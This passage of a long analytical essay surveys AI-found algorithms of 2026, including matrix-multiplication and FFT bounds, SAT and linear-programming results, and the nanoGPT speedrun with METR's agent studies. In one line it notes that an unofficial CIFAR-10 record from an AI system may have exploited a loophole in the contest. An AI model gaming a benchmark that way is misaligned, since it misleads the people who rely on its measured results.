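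*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an elementary proof of a similar step. Suppose a program needs w products with different left-hand inputs A₁, A₂ and so on, but has a fast method only for products that share a left-hand input. It can construct a polynomial that equals A₁ at the point 1, A₂ at the point 2, and so on. The polynomial has a single value at each point, so all w products share a left-hand input there. Applying the fast method at 2w − 1 points is enough to recover the separate products. This increases the work by less than a factor of two, which the savings from the rest of the construction can outweigh.

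To get down to 9/4, OpenAI used polynomial multiplication as the cheap and valuable problem. Two polynomials with a coefficients each take a² multiplications by the standard method but only 2a − 1 by interpolation. The computer evaluates both at 2a − 1 points, multiplies the values, and finds the polynomial that passes through the results. Its value is harder to determine, because the multiplications don't naturally form a matrix product. Let P(a, b) be the value of multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b. The proof uses three facts:

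1. P(1, b) = b, because multiplying a list of b numbers by a single number is already a simple matrix product.
2. Returns diminish: each extra coefficient adds no more value than the one before.
3. P(a, 4a − 1) is at least three times P(a, a).

The third fact depends on a packing trick. Suppose polynomial A has two coefficients. To multiply it by three others at once, the computer builds a polynomial with seven coefficients. It puts P₁ in positions 0 and 1, P₂ in positions 5 and 6, and ε times a third polynomial, Q, in positions 2 to 4. The parts of the product with A then fall in these positions:

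| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × P₁ | ● | ● | ● | | | | | |
| ε × A × Q | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| A × P₂ | | | | | | ● | ● | ● |

Positions 3 and 4 contain only the ε term, so dividing them by ε gives the two middle coefficients of A × Q. At positions 2 and 5, the ε term is a negligible error. The large product takes 2 + 7 − 1 = 8 multiplications, whereas the standard method takes 12, four for each of the three smaller problems.

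The exponent follows from these facts. Suppose P(a, a) grows like a^d. Then making both polynomials 1% longer raises the value by d%, so by symmetry making only one of them 1% longer raises it by d/2%. Because returns diminish, making one polynomial 300% longer can add at most 3d/2 times the original value. By the third fact, it adds at least twice the original value, so 3d/2 is at least 2, and d is at least 4/3. Multiplying two polynomials of length a therefore has a value of at least about a^(4/3) and takes 2a − 1 multiplications. For large a, this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

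OpenAI's proof is 13 pages long. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it shows indirectly that suitable algorithms exist, without constructing one. Its Lean version covers the complex numbers. Within six weeks, several mathematicians had simplified or extended the proof. Pass and Shpilka (2026) turned it into explicit algorithms in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Doğan and colleagues proved the bound for every field (any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide) and published their own Lean proof.

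In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) also covered every field and extended the result to rectangular matrices. For example, multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes barely more than n⁴ steps, about as many as writing down the answer. The standard method takes n⁵ steps. They also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can bring ω below 9/4.

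### The matching lower bound

A limit on one type of proof leaves open whether some other algorithm is faster. On 24 November OpenAI ruled out a faster algorithm with a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's bound of about 2.5n², had shown only that matrix multiplication takes at least a constant times n² operations (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

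The proof is by contradiction and uses tensor networks, which are collections of small tables linked by shared variables. Each table depends on at most three bits, and the whole network tests whether all the words in a list are different. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, applying it repeatedly would shrink these networks below the minimum size proved in companion papers, so no such algorithm exists. The 9/4 comes from a geometric measure of cost, in which the three indices of a matrix product form a triangle and the critical shape is a tripod with three equal arms.

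In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by the proof of a lower bound than by the value itself. He had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ.

The Lean proof shows that ω = 9/4 over every field for programs that add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division and gives a bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size n. The Lean proof covers neither, though Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

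In this arithmetic model, the lower bound rules out the n² log n algorithm that Hutter hoped for in 2002, but it does not cover programs that work on the individual bits of the entries. Sheffield's argument about Hutter's algorithm still works with 9/4 in place of 2, since Pass's explicit algorithms have proofs and simple time bounds.

### Why an exponent is not a speed-up

If the new method takes C·n^(9/4) operations and the standard method takes n³, the new one is faster only when n^(3/4) is greater than C.

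| Constant C | New method wins above n = | Entries in each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 million | 100 million | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 billion | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

With a constant of a million, the smallest matrices that benefit would each take up 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per entry. The weight matrices of language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands of rows, so a useful method would need a constant in the thousands at most. Strassen's method uses n^2.81 operations, fewer than the standard method, so a method with a constant of a million would beat it only on matrices with more than about 60 billion rows.

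Pass calls the explicit algorithm's constants enormous but gives no figure. The formulas in the proof allow a rough estimate of how large the matrices must be before the construction beats Strassen's exponent. Pass extends the packing trick to compute c + 2 polynomial products with c slightly larger multiplications, and applies it in many variables at once. The exponent approaches 9/4 only as c grows. With c = 4 it stays above 2.56, with c = 10 above 2.36, and with c = 100 above 2.26. Each additional variable multiplies the number of rows by about c + 2, and it takes dozens of variables to make up for losses such as the factor of two for separating the inputs. Even with the best choice of c, the matrices need something like 10⁶⁰ rows, which is far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

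Operation counts also leave out the time a chip spends moving numbers to and from memory. Suppose a chip can do 500 operations in the time it takes to move one number. On 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, one level of Strassen's method does seven half-size products instead of eight, which saves about 17 billion operations. But its 18 additions each read two half-size matrices and write a third, moving 226 million numbers in total. In that time, the chip could do 113 billion operations. Engineers can avoid much of this memory traffic by merging the additions into the multiplication kernel, but that requires specially written code.

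Fast methods can also lose accuracy. Suppose a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 0.001 and b₂₂ = 1,000, so the correct value of c₁₂ is 0.001. Strassen's method first computes b₁₂ − b₂₂ = −999.999, which the 16-bit formats common in AI round to −1,000. M₃ is then −1,000 and M₅ is 1,000, so the computed c₁₂ is 0. The ε trick is even more sensitive to rounding. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format designed for AI, rounds the earlier example's 7.004, 14.010 and 21.018 to 7, 14 and 21, so the sum is 0 instead of 32. Pass's algorithm avoids this problem by removing ε and using only whole numbers, but removing ε takes extra multiplications.

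Finally, AI chips have dedicated circuits for the standard method. They pass rows and columns through a grid of multipliers that add up the results along the way. A method that replaces multiplications with separate additions shifts work from these circuits to slower, general-purpose ones.

### Better formulas for small matrices

Better formulas for small matrices are more likely to be useful, because they don't need huge inputs. For 4-by-4 matrices, applying Strassen's formulas twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. A set of formulas with 48 multiplications has 2,304 coefficients, and a computer can verify it by checking 4,096 equations. Finding such formulas is therefore an inversion problem, but it is far too large for Levin's search.

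In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search as a single-player game. Each move adds a product, and the goal is to complete a correct set of formulas in as few moves as possible. Trained by reinforcement learning, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 47 products, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found formulas with 48 products for complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's 49 in that setting.

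Applying the 48-product formulas repeatedly gives an exponent of 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method. On matrices with 4,096 rows, they use 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method but have the same problems with memory and rounding. The original formulas use complex numbers, while neural networks use real numbers, but mathematicians soon found a 48-product version for real matrices.

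Better formulas for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices may exist. For complex numbers, the minimum number of multiplications is between 28 and 48, but nobody knows exactly what it is. The 28 comes from the exact form of Bläser's older lower bound, 2.5n² − 3n. OpenAI's new lower bound is only 12 at this size, and it becomes the stronger of the two only at around 600 rows.

### The Fourier transform and integer multiplication

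The Fourier transform converts a list of n samples, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones use it. Computing it directly takes about n² steps, but the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about n log₂ n.

The FFT also speeds up the multiplication of large whole numbers. *What AI math is like* (2026) uses the example of 1,234 × 5,678. Multiplying two polynomials that have these digits as coefficients gives the coefficients 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. The transform makes the polynomial step fast because the computer then only has to multiply the two transformed lists position by position.

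OpenAI's method for multiplying in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which it released in October 2026, saves time inside the transform:

1. It arranges the values in a grid with many dimensions, whose side lengths are different prime numbers. The transform of the whole list then consists of small transforms along each dimension.
2. The small transforms contain many butterflies, which are steps that combine two numbers. The method carries out the butterflies for k dimensions at the same time. Together they form a Walsh transform, which acts on 2^k numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and normally takes k rounds.
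3. It processes a huge number of Walsh transforms together. Some start at a different stage from others, and the method exchanges numbers between them by adding and subtracting. With two transforms, the detour costs as much as it saves, but with a large enough batch the method comes out slightly ahead.

The result is a bound of O(n(log n)^(1−ε)) with ε = 2^(−182). Even for numbers with 10⁸⁰ bits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the factor (log n)^ε saves about one part in 10⁵⁴.

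David Harvey, who had found the previous best method with Joris van der Hoeven, spent two weeks studying the new one, mainly by asking an AI model to explain it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) called the bound plausible, though he had not checked most of the details, and said that a Lean proof would greatly increase confidence in it. Most experts had believed that n log n was optimal. Harvey also disagreed with commentators who mocked the tiny ε. Martin Fürer's improvement in 2007 was smaller than a factor of log log n, and later ones were smaller still. Any fixed power of log n, however tiny, eventually exceeds log log n by any margin. The gap is therefore huge by the standards of the field, but the practical benefit depends on the value of ε.

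A related result for the Fourier transform had ε = 10^(−13). Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, judged it to be of no practical value "for now", but added that the improvement might grow. Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI improved on that result by proving that the transform takes about n·√(log n) operations and that no method can do substantially better. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this holds for linear circuits, in which every gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values and the number of operations is the number of gates.

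The faster method again starts from Walsh transforms. When it processes many inputs together, a polynomial predicts the result at almost every position, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of dimensions. The positions where the prediction fails are known in advance, so the method can repair them. For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that a smaller circuit would let the transform be written as the sum of two matrices that are both too simple to produce it. Earlier proofs that n log n steps are necessary all needed extra assumptions. For example, Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof assumed that no weight in the circuit is larger than 1.

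The Lean proof covers both directions. A blogger called Ikesan rebuilt it on a laptop chip in about four hours. As a test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, and the checker rejected the altered version.

Even with equal constants, the gain would be modest. For n = 2³⁰, or about a billion samples, log n is 30 and its square root is about 5.5, so the new method would be at most about 5.5 times as fast. For a million samples, it would be at most about 4.5 times as fast. According to Maier, the paper gives no explicit constants and no implementation. Its circuits may contain enormous or numerically delicate weights, and the model ignores the time spent on memory access, which dominates the running time of real FFT software. The lower bound also prevents further research from making the gain much larger in this model.

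### Linear programming and satisfiability

On 24 November OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements). "Strongly polynomial" means that a polynomial limits the number of arithmetic steps, however many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, considers finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in the field, but the result doesn't show that the algorithm is faster than existing software. A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents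 a method that counts all the solutions and whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model wrote 14 million tokens (pieces of words) to find the core algorithm, without human input, and Anthropic has a Lean proof of the result.

### Which results are usable

Most of the new algorithms appear to be galactic, according to *What AI math is like*.

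| Result | Gain in theory | Usable in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen's formulas | n^2.81 instead of n³ | Yes, for large matrices with well-tuned code |
| AlphaTensor's and AlphaEvolve's formulas | One or two products fewer than Strassen for 4-by-4 matrices | Possibly, for a small gain |
| Matrix multiplication with exponent 9/4 | n^2.25 instead of n^2.37 | No, the constants are enormous |
| Fourier transform in n·√(log n) | At most 5.5 times as fast for a billion samples | No |
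| Integer multiplication below n log n | About one part in 10⁵⁴ | No |
| Linear programming | Number of steps independent of the number of digits | Not yet known |
| Satisfiability | Less than exponential time | No |

The satisfiability algorithms have the best-documented crossover points. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions that make up the formula). Majdoddin (2026) calculated in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, on formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm originally overtook the best known methods at about 2^33,858 clauses.

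Three days after Anthropic published its paper, Majdoddin had reduced that figure to about 2⁴²⁰, again with the help of Claude models. This shows that AI can now improve a new algorithm's constants quickly, but 2⁴²⁰ is still about 10¹²⁶. Majdoddin also proved that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can offer any gain on inputs with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants, so a usable version would need a new idea.

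## Public speed records

Public speed competitions are better evidence than the new algorithms of late 2026 on whether practical methods improve faster now that AI helps search for them. Most of those algorithms are too slow to use, which makes them poor evidence. In the competitions, the hardware and goal stay the same for years, anyone can time an entry, and past records show how quickly people improved the method before they used AI.

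### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), an entry must bring the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text down to 3.28, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. The loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

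Contestants may change the network, the code and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of text), but not the stream of training text. Since the loss varies from run to run, they have to submit enough runs to make passing by luck unlikely.

| Date | Record | Change that set it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point, a reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
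| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | Faster attention over longer passages |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | Smaller batches |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | A simpler way to reuse earlier results in the network |
| May 2026 | 81 seconds | A correction to the output of attention |
| By late October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Several changes at once |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | A lookup table of phrases |

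Progress was uneven even before the last two entries. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell 20% by October.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, classified the first 77 records, which 36 contributors had set by March 2026. Together, the records made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing techniques for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. The early records mostly used what researchers elsewhere already knew, but a third of the records set after January 2025 were inventions.

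Estimates of the total gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 depend on what they count. METR cites estimates that training time on the same hardware fell about 700-fold and that cost fell about 75-fold. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original nanoGPT, as saying the cost fell 600-fold, from $43,000 to $73. Karpathy's figure is for a larger version of GPT-2 and includes gains from newer chips.

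### What a theorem could have established

Some of the improvements make a calculation faster without changing its result. For example, Muon multiplies a matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). In the product, the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, so a kernel can calculate about half the entries and copy the rest. A record in 2025 used this fact, along with a new memory layout, to save 1.6%. Other records merged several operations into one kernel, or sent data between chips while the chips were still calculating. Checkers such as Volta and LARK can prove that some changes of this kind are correct.

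*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that almost all of the speed-up came from reducing the number of arithmetic operations, rather than from software that carries them out faster. Much of that reduction came from learning more from each token. By early 2025, training needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion.

Muon illustrates how theory and experiment divide the work. A proposed change to a weight matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal by applying this polynomial to each of them five times:

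3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. It gets close to 1 quickly but never settles there, and a mathematician could prove that the results stay between about 0.68 and 1.13. Jordan found by experiment that this is accurate enough for training. An AI agent later calculated coefficients that made the strengths more equal, but the model trained with them did worse.

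The record of May 2026 depended even more on trial. In djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, three students describe a few dozen attempts, most of which made training slower or the loss worse. The one that worked changes attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. The output y of attention contains a component in the direction v̂ of the current token's own value vector, which the network already has from another route. The students subtracted part of it:

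y ← y − tanh(α) · (y · v̂) · v̂

Subtracting the whole component in three layers narrowly missed the target loss. The strength of the subtraction, α, was then learned separately for each attention head, and its values ranged from 0.08 to 0.96. With this correction in six layers, the model could reach the target in 1,410 steps instead of 1,440, which saved about 0.6 seconds. A later entry saved another 0.3 seconds by rewriting the formula to give the same result with less computation. A theorem prover could have found that rewrite, but nothing in the algebra predicts that the correction would reduce the number of steps.

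The students also wrongly calculated that training on shorter passages first would save about three seconds. Each step did become faster, but the software recompiled the program every time the length changed, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

A formal system could in principle prove that a given program reaches a loss of 3.28 in 1,410 steps, but tracing the whole computation would take longer than training the model.

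### How much AI had contributed by August 2026

As of April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. Based on the times compiled in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), those four together reduced training time by 3.8%, while all 41 records from the first of the four to the last reduced it by 44%. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

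In July, METR (2026) used interviews with two prolific contributors to estimate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents on the March record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements.

METR summarises each agent's result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human would do equally well. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000, equivalent to a gain of at most about 1.2%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test omits the most common arrangement, people working with AI.

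Other groups' agents achieved more. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest that is scored by training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimizer. Without internet access, the agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap.

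None of Prime Intellect's runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the best models differed mainly in how they tested them. They repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried ideas that had failed with an earlier version of the program. Closing the gap to the existing human record is evidence of research skill, but it doesn't advance the state of the art.

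### Seven series and one contrast

In the August 2026 note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR checked whether seven measures of algorithmic progress changed pace around January 2026.

| Series | Progress as of August 2026 | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT training time | About 700-fold since 2019 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy | 2.59 seconds cut by about 23% | The latest record |
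| Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in 2022 to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB, best known solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | About 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013 | One speed patch of 0.6% |
| Hutter Prize, compressing 1 GB of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None |
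| Matrix multiplication exponent, ω | Down 0.0024 in six improvements after 2010 | None |

They saw no clear acceleration in any of the seven. The CIFAR-10 record, set by a system from the company Hiverge on a single A100 chip, was not an unusually large improvement for that contest. An even faster time of 1.828 seconds was unofficial, and it was unclear whether the program had exploited a loophole. Gurobi's four releases together gave a speedup of only 1.4 times, but the company tests a new version once a year, so in August the series had no data for 2026. Stockfish has the most regular measurements. Each development version plays 20,000 games against the same old opponent on the same machine, and the ratings show no change in the rate of improvement.

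Disclosures of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, and AI demonstrably found 18 of those 39. The count for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Microsoft's rose from 1,243 to 1,927 by 11 August, about 2.5 times the previous year's rate. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities had credits showing any sign of AI involvement, so either the credits miss most of AI's contribution or something else caused much of the rise. The most severe categories grew more slowly, as did the number of vulnerabilities that attackers used.

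METR also thought discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated, though it found this harder to measure. It would be puzzling if optimization were the exception, since a kernel or a training program has a clear score that an AI system can try to improve.

### Two sudden changes after August

The series for ω was out of date within weeks. METR had written that every improvement in the series came from a human proof, and that AI had improved only formulas for matrices of fixed size. By 2 October, OpenAI had lowered the upper bound on ω from about 2.371 to 2.25, a reduction fifty times as large as that of the previous 14 years.

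The nanoGPT record then fell from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in a single step. Brunborg uses processors that had been mostly idle to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. For each short sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often come next. The language model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On rare passages, such as the "If you prick us, do we not bleed?" speech in *The Merchant of Venice*, the hints raise the typical probability of the correct token from 1–3% to 83–97%. Most of the gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

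By Brunborg's count, this one change reduced the time by 83%, slightly more than all the records since January 2025 combined. Including it would raise the estimated total gain since 2019 from 700-fold to roughly 9,000-fold. But that comparison is questionable, because much of the prediction now comes from a lookup table instead of the trained network. The table also draws on about 50 times as much text as a whole training run used in early 2025.

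The record isn't evidence of acceleration by AI, either. Brunborg presents it as a personal project, and the list of records doesn't show how much AI helped with any of them. The jump undermines METR's assumption that progress on nanoGPT is regular. At $2,500 for each 1%, a reduction of this size should have cost about $440,000 in human labour. Since one idea can be worth that much, a few months of steady progress don't reliably predict progress over the next few months.

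The August finding no longer holds for ω, clearly because of AI. The pace of the nanoGPT record has also changed, but the cause is less clear. The other five series show no sign of acceleration up to August.

### Why optimization might have lagged

METR suggests four possible reasons for the contrast with vulnerabilities, which can all be true at once. One is a difference in spending. In April 2026 Anthropic offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, whereas the public speed contests run largely on volunteers' time and borrowed chips. Experiments also cost more than ideas, making up 70% to 90% of the bill in most of METR's nanoGPT runs. A series may therefore stay flat because nobody has used a strong enough model on it for long enough.

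Some of these problems may also be harder for language models than others. An agent can often confirm a suspected vulnerability with one working attack, but an agent improving a training program has to detect a small effect in noisy results. The attention correction of May 2026 lowered the average loss by 0.00076, while the loss of the unmodified program varied from run to run by about twice that, so the students needed ten runs of each version. Proofs have no such noise, which may have helped with ω. Experts have also spent years tuning many of the programs in METR's table, so a new idea has to beat a version whose parts already work well together.

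Poor data could hide an acceleration or create a false one. Competitions record successes but not failed attempts or computing costs, and contributors needn't mention that they used AI. METR thinks unacknowledged AI use could conceivably have caused the faster progress on nanoGPT from September 2025. Counts of vulnerabilities could suggest a false acceleration, because they rise when more people look for vulnerabilities or report minor ones. AI agents collected and analysed the data for METR's note, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

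The remaining explanation is that laboratories make discoveries but keep them secret. A faster training method is a commercial advantage, so a company has less reason to publish it than to report a vulnerability in someone else's software.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories have published a few figures, and METR quotes the main ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6 said that the model had launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that a large one can check them all at once. The improvements made token generation more than 15% more efficient. That reduces the cost of running a model, including in experiments that generate a lot of text, but it doesn't speed up ordinary pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text).

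Both figures describe successes that the companies chose to announce. They don't show how many other improvements the companies made, how much those cost, or whether the pace has changed.

Anthropic has also limited what outsiders can do with its models. The system card for Claude Fable 5 describes measures that make the model less effective at frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems or AI chips. Anthropic did not at first tell users when these measures took effect, but later made them visible. Fable 5 still won Prime Intellect's comparison, so the measures seem to allow research on small models. On larger projects, though, public results may understate what the model can do inside Anthropic.

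Public records set a minimum for what private laboratories know, since the laboratories can read them too. Some of the methods have proved useful at much larger scale. Muon began in the speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted it. In 2024 Jordan applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the usual size, and reached GPT-2's performance for $233 instead of $576. But Jordan expects some of the tricks to stop working in larger models. A lookup table may be one of them, because a large model trained on far more text already stores many more phrases.

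The records can't show how far laboratories are ahead of this minimum, or whether their lead is growing, because they would look the same whether a company had found nothing or had not published what it found. The abilities of released models provide indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason before answering. But capabilities also improve when companies spend more on computing and data, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

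## From faster algorithms to faster AI development

Of the seven cases, those with the strongest guarantees have contributed least to training AI models.

| Case | What it needs | What it guarantees | Contribution to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin's search | A verifier | Speed within a constant factor of the best program | None |
| Hutter's algorithm | A formal specification | Correct answers on every input, and near-optimal speed among provable programs on large inputs | None |
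| Gödel machine | Axioms about itself and its environment | Every rewrite raises expected utility, if the axioms are true | None; its successors edit only the code around a model |
| AlphaProof | A formal statement, a proof checker and a guidance model | Every accepted proof is valid | None directly |
| AlphaEvolve | A scoring function and a language model | Nothing beyond what the tests cover | Gemini's training time down 1% |
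| OpenAI's matrix and Fourier algorithms | A formal statement, a proof checker and a language model | Fewer operations on large enough inputs | None; the methods are not yet practical |
| Public speed records | A timed test | A measured time on that test | Muon, which the developers of two large models adopted |

In every case, one part of the process proposes a program or proof and another evaluates it, so the proposer needn't be reliable. This answers an old objection from the online essay *AI is not enough*, that AI can't keep finding better algorithms because each one would need an earlier algorithm to find it, and so on without end. A reader replied that a process with no guarantees of its own can still output an algorithm along with a proof that the algorithm meets a specification. The reader imagined a "giant-and-horrible combination of theorem prover, sandbox, code mutator", which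 is close to the systems of 2026.

The cases differ in how much the judgment covers, from a single answer in Levin's search to every input in Hutter's. A narrower judgment is often more useful for speed, because developers train models on particular chips with matrices of particular sizes. Timing an algorithm on those chips, with those sizes, measures the speed they care about.

Theorem proving could still speed up AI development in three ways. It could show that a faster subroutine gives the same results as the one it replaces. It could help researchers find a better learning method. Practising on proofs could also make a model better at research and programming in general.

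### Proved faster subroutines

Training repeats a few exactly defined operations many times, so a prover can check whether a faster version of one gives the same results as the slower version. Systems such as LARK already do this for kernels. A better subroutine from AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, though Google found it by testing rather than by proof.

Such a saving can be judged by how long hardware growth would take to provide the same benefit. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, hardware growth takes ln(s)/ln(2.5) years to provide an s-fold speed-up. Cutting training time by 1% is a speed-up of 1/0.99, which hardware growth would match in 0.011 years, or four days.

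| Gain | Equivalent growth in chip sales |
|---|---|
| Gemini's training time reduced by 1% | 4 days |
| The same kernel made infinitely fast, saving 4% to 5% | 16 to 20 days |
| A year of NVIDIA's software changes on one benchmark, 27% | 3 months |
| Training twice as fast, as Klarna reported | 9 months |
| nanoGPT training 31 times as fast, from 2024 to March 2026 | 3.7 years |

Savings add up, but engineers would have to find another 1% every four days to match the growth in chips. The nanoGPT gain is different because most of it came from better learning methods, but it applies to a small model.

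The idea that an AI could speed itself up by proving theorems about its own code dates back to at least 2010. In an online discussion that year, a programmer described an AI that uses partial evaluation, which means specialising a program to inputs known in advance. For example, a program that computes xⁿ with a loop becomes x·x·x·x once n is fixed at 4. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs line by line, and specialising it to one of them produces a compiled version of that program, which runs faster. The speedup depends partly on a theorem prover, because the compiler can leave out the check for an error if the prover shows that the error never occurs. The imagined AI notices that its compiler's prover is weak, proves some of the missing theorems itself, and recompiles its own code so that it runs faster.

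The programmer then gave reasons for doubt. Partial evaluation seemed to offer only linear speed-ups, so a sorting method that takes on the order of n² steps would still do so after compilation. A prover might confirm that a better sorting method gives the same results, but in 2010 a person had to guide the proof. Proving that two programs give the same results also doesn't show which is faster.

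Another participant replied that only the two programs' equivalence needs a proof, since running both on sample inputs will usually show which is faster. A third warned that such tests can mislead. A simple version of quicksort, a normally fast sorting method, always compares items with the first one in the list. If a list of a million items is already in order, this version needs about 500 billion comparisons instead of the usual 28 million. Random tests would almost never include a sorted list, but real users would often supply one, because inputs with short descriptions are common in practice.

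Researchers who verify AI kernels now use proofs to establish equivalence and measurements to compare speed, as the second participant suggested. The quicksort problem matters less for kernels, because the time a matrix multiplication takes depends mainly on the sizes of the matrices, which developers know. Language models have also removed much of the need for a person to guide the prover. But recompiling is still a one-off gain, because once the AI has removed every unnecessary check, it needs a new algorithm to go any faster.

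### Better learning methods

A new learning method changes what the model learns, so the old method can't serve as its specification. Nobody has a formal definition of good learning to use instead, so researchers judge learning methods by training models with them.

Theory can help developers decide what to try. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict how well a larger model will do. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann used them to calculate the best balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The formulas implied that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same computing power.

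This prediction succeeded, but the formulas summarise measurements, and no theorem guarantees that they will hold for the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists this correction among the easy gains that AI research has used up, since researchers can make each discovery only once.

A more exact calculation doesn't always help, either. Muon's more precise coefficients made the trained model worse, so a proof that they came closer to the mathematical ideal would have been correct but misleading.

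### Skills learned from proofs

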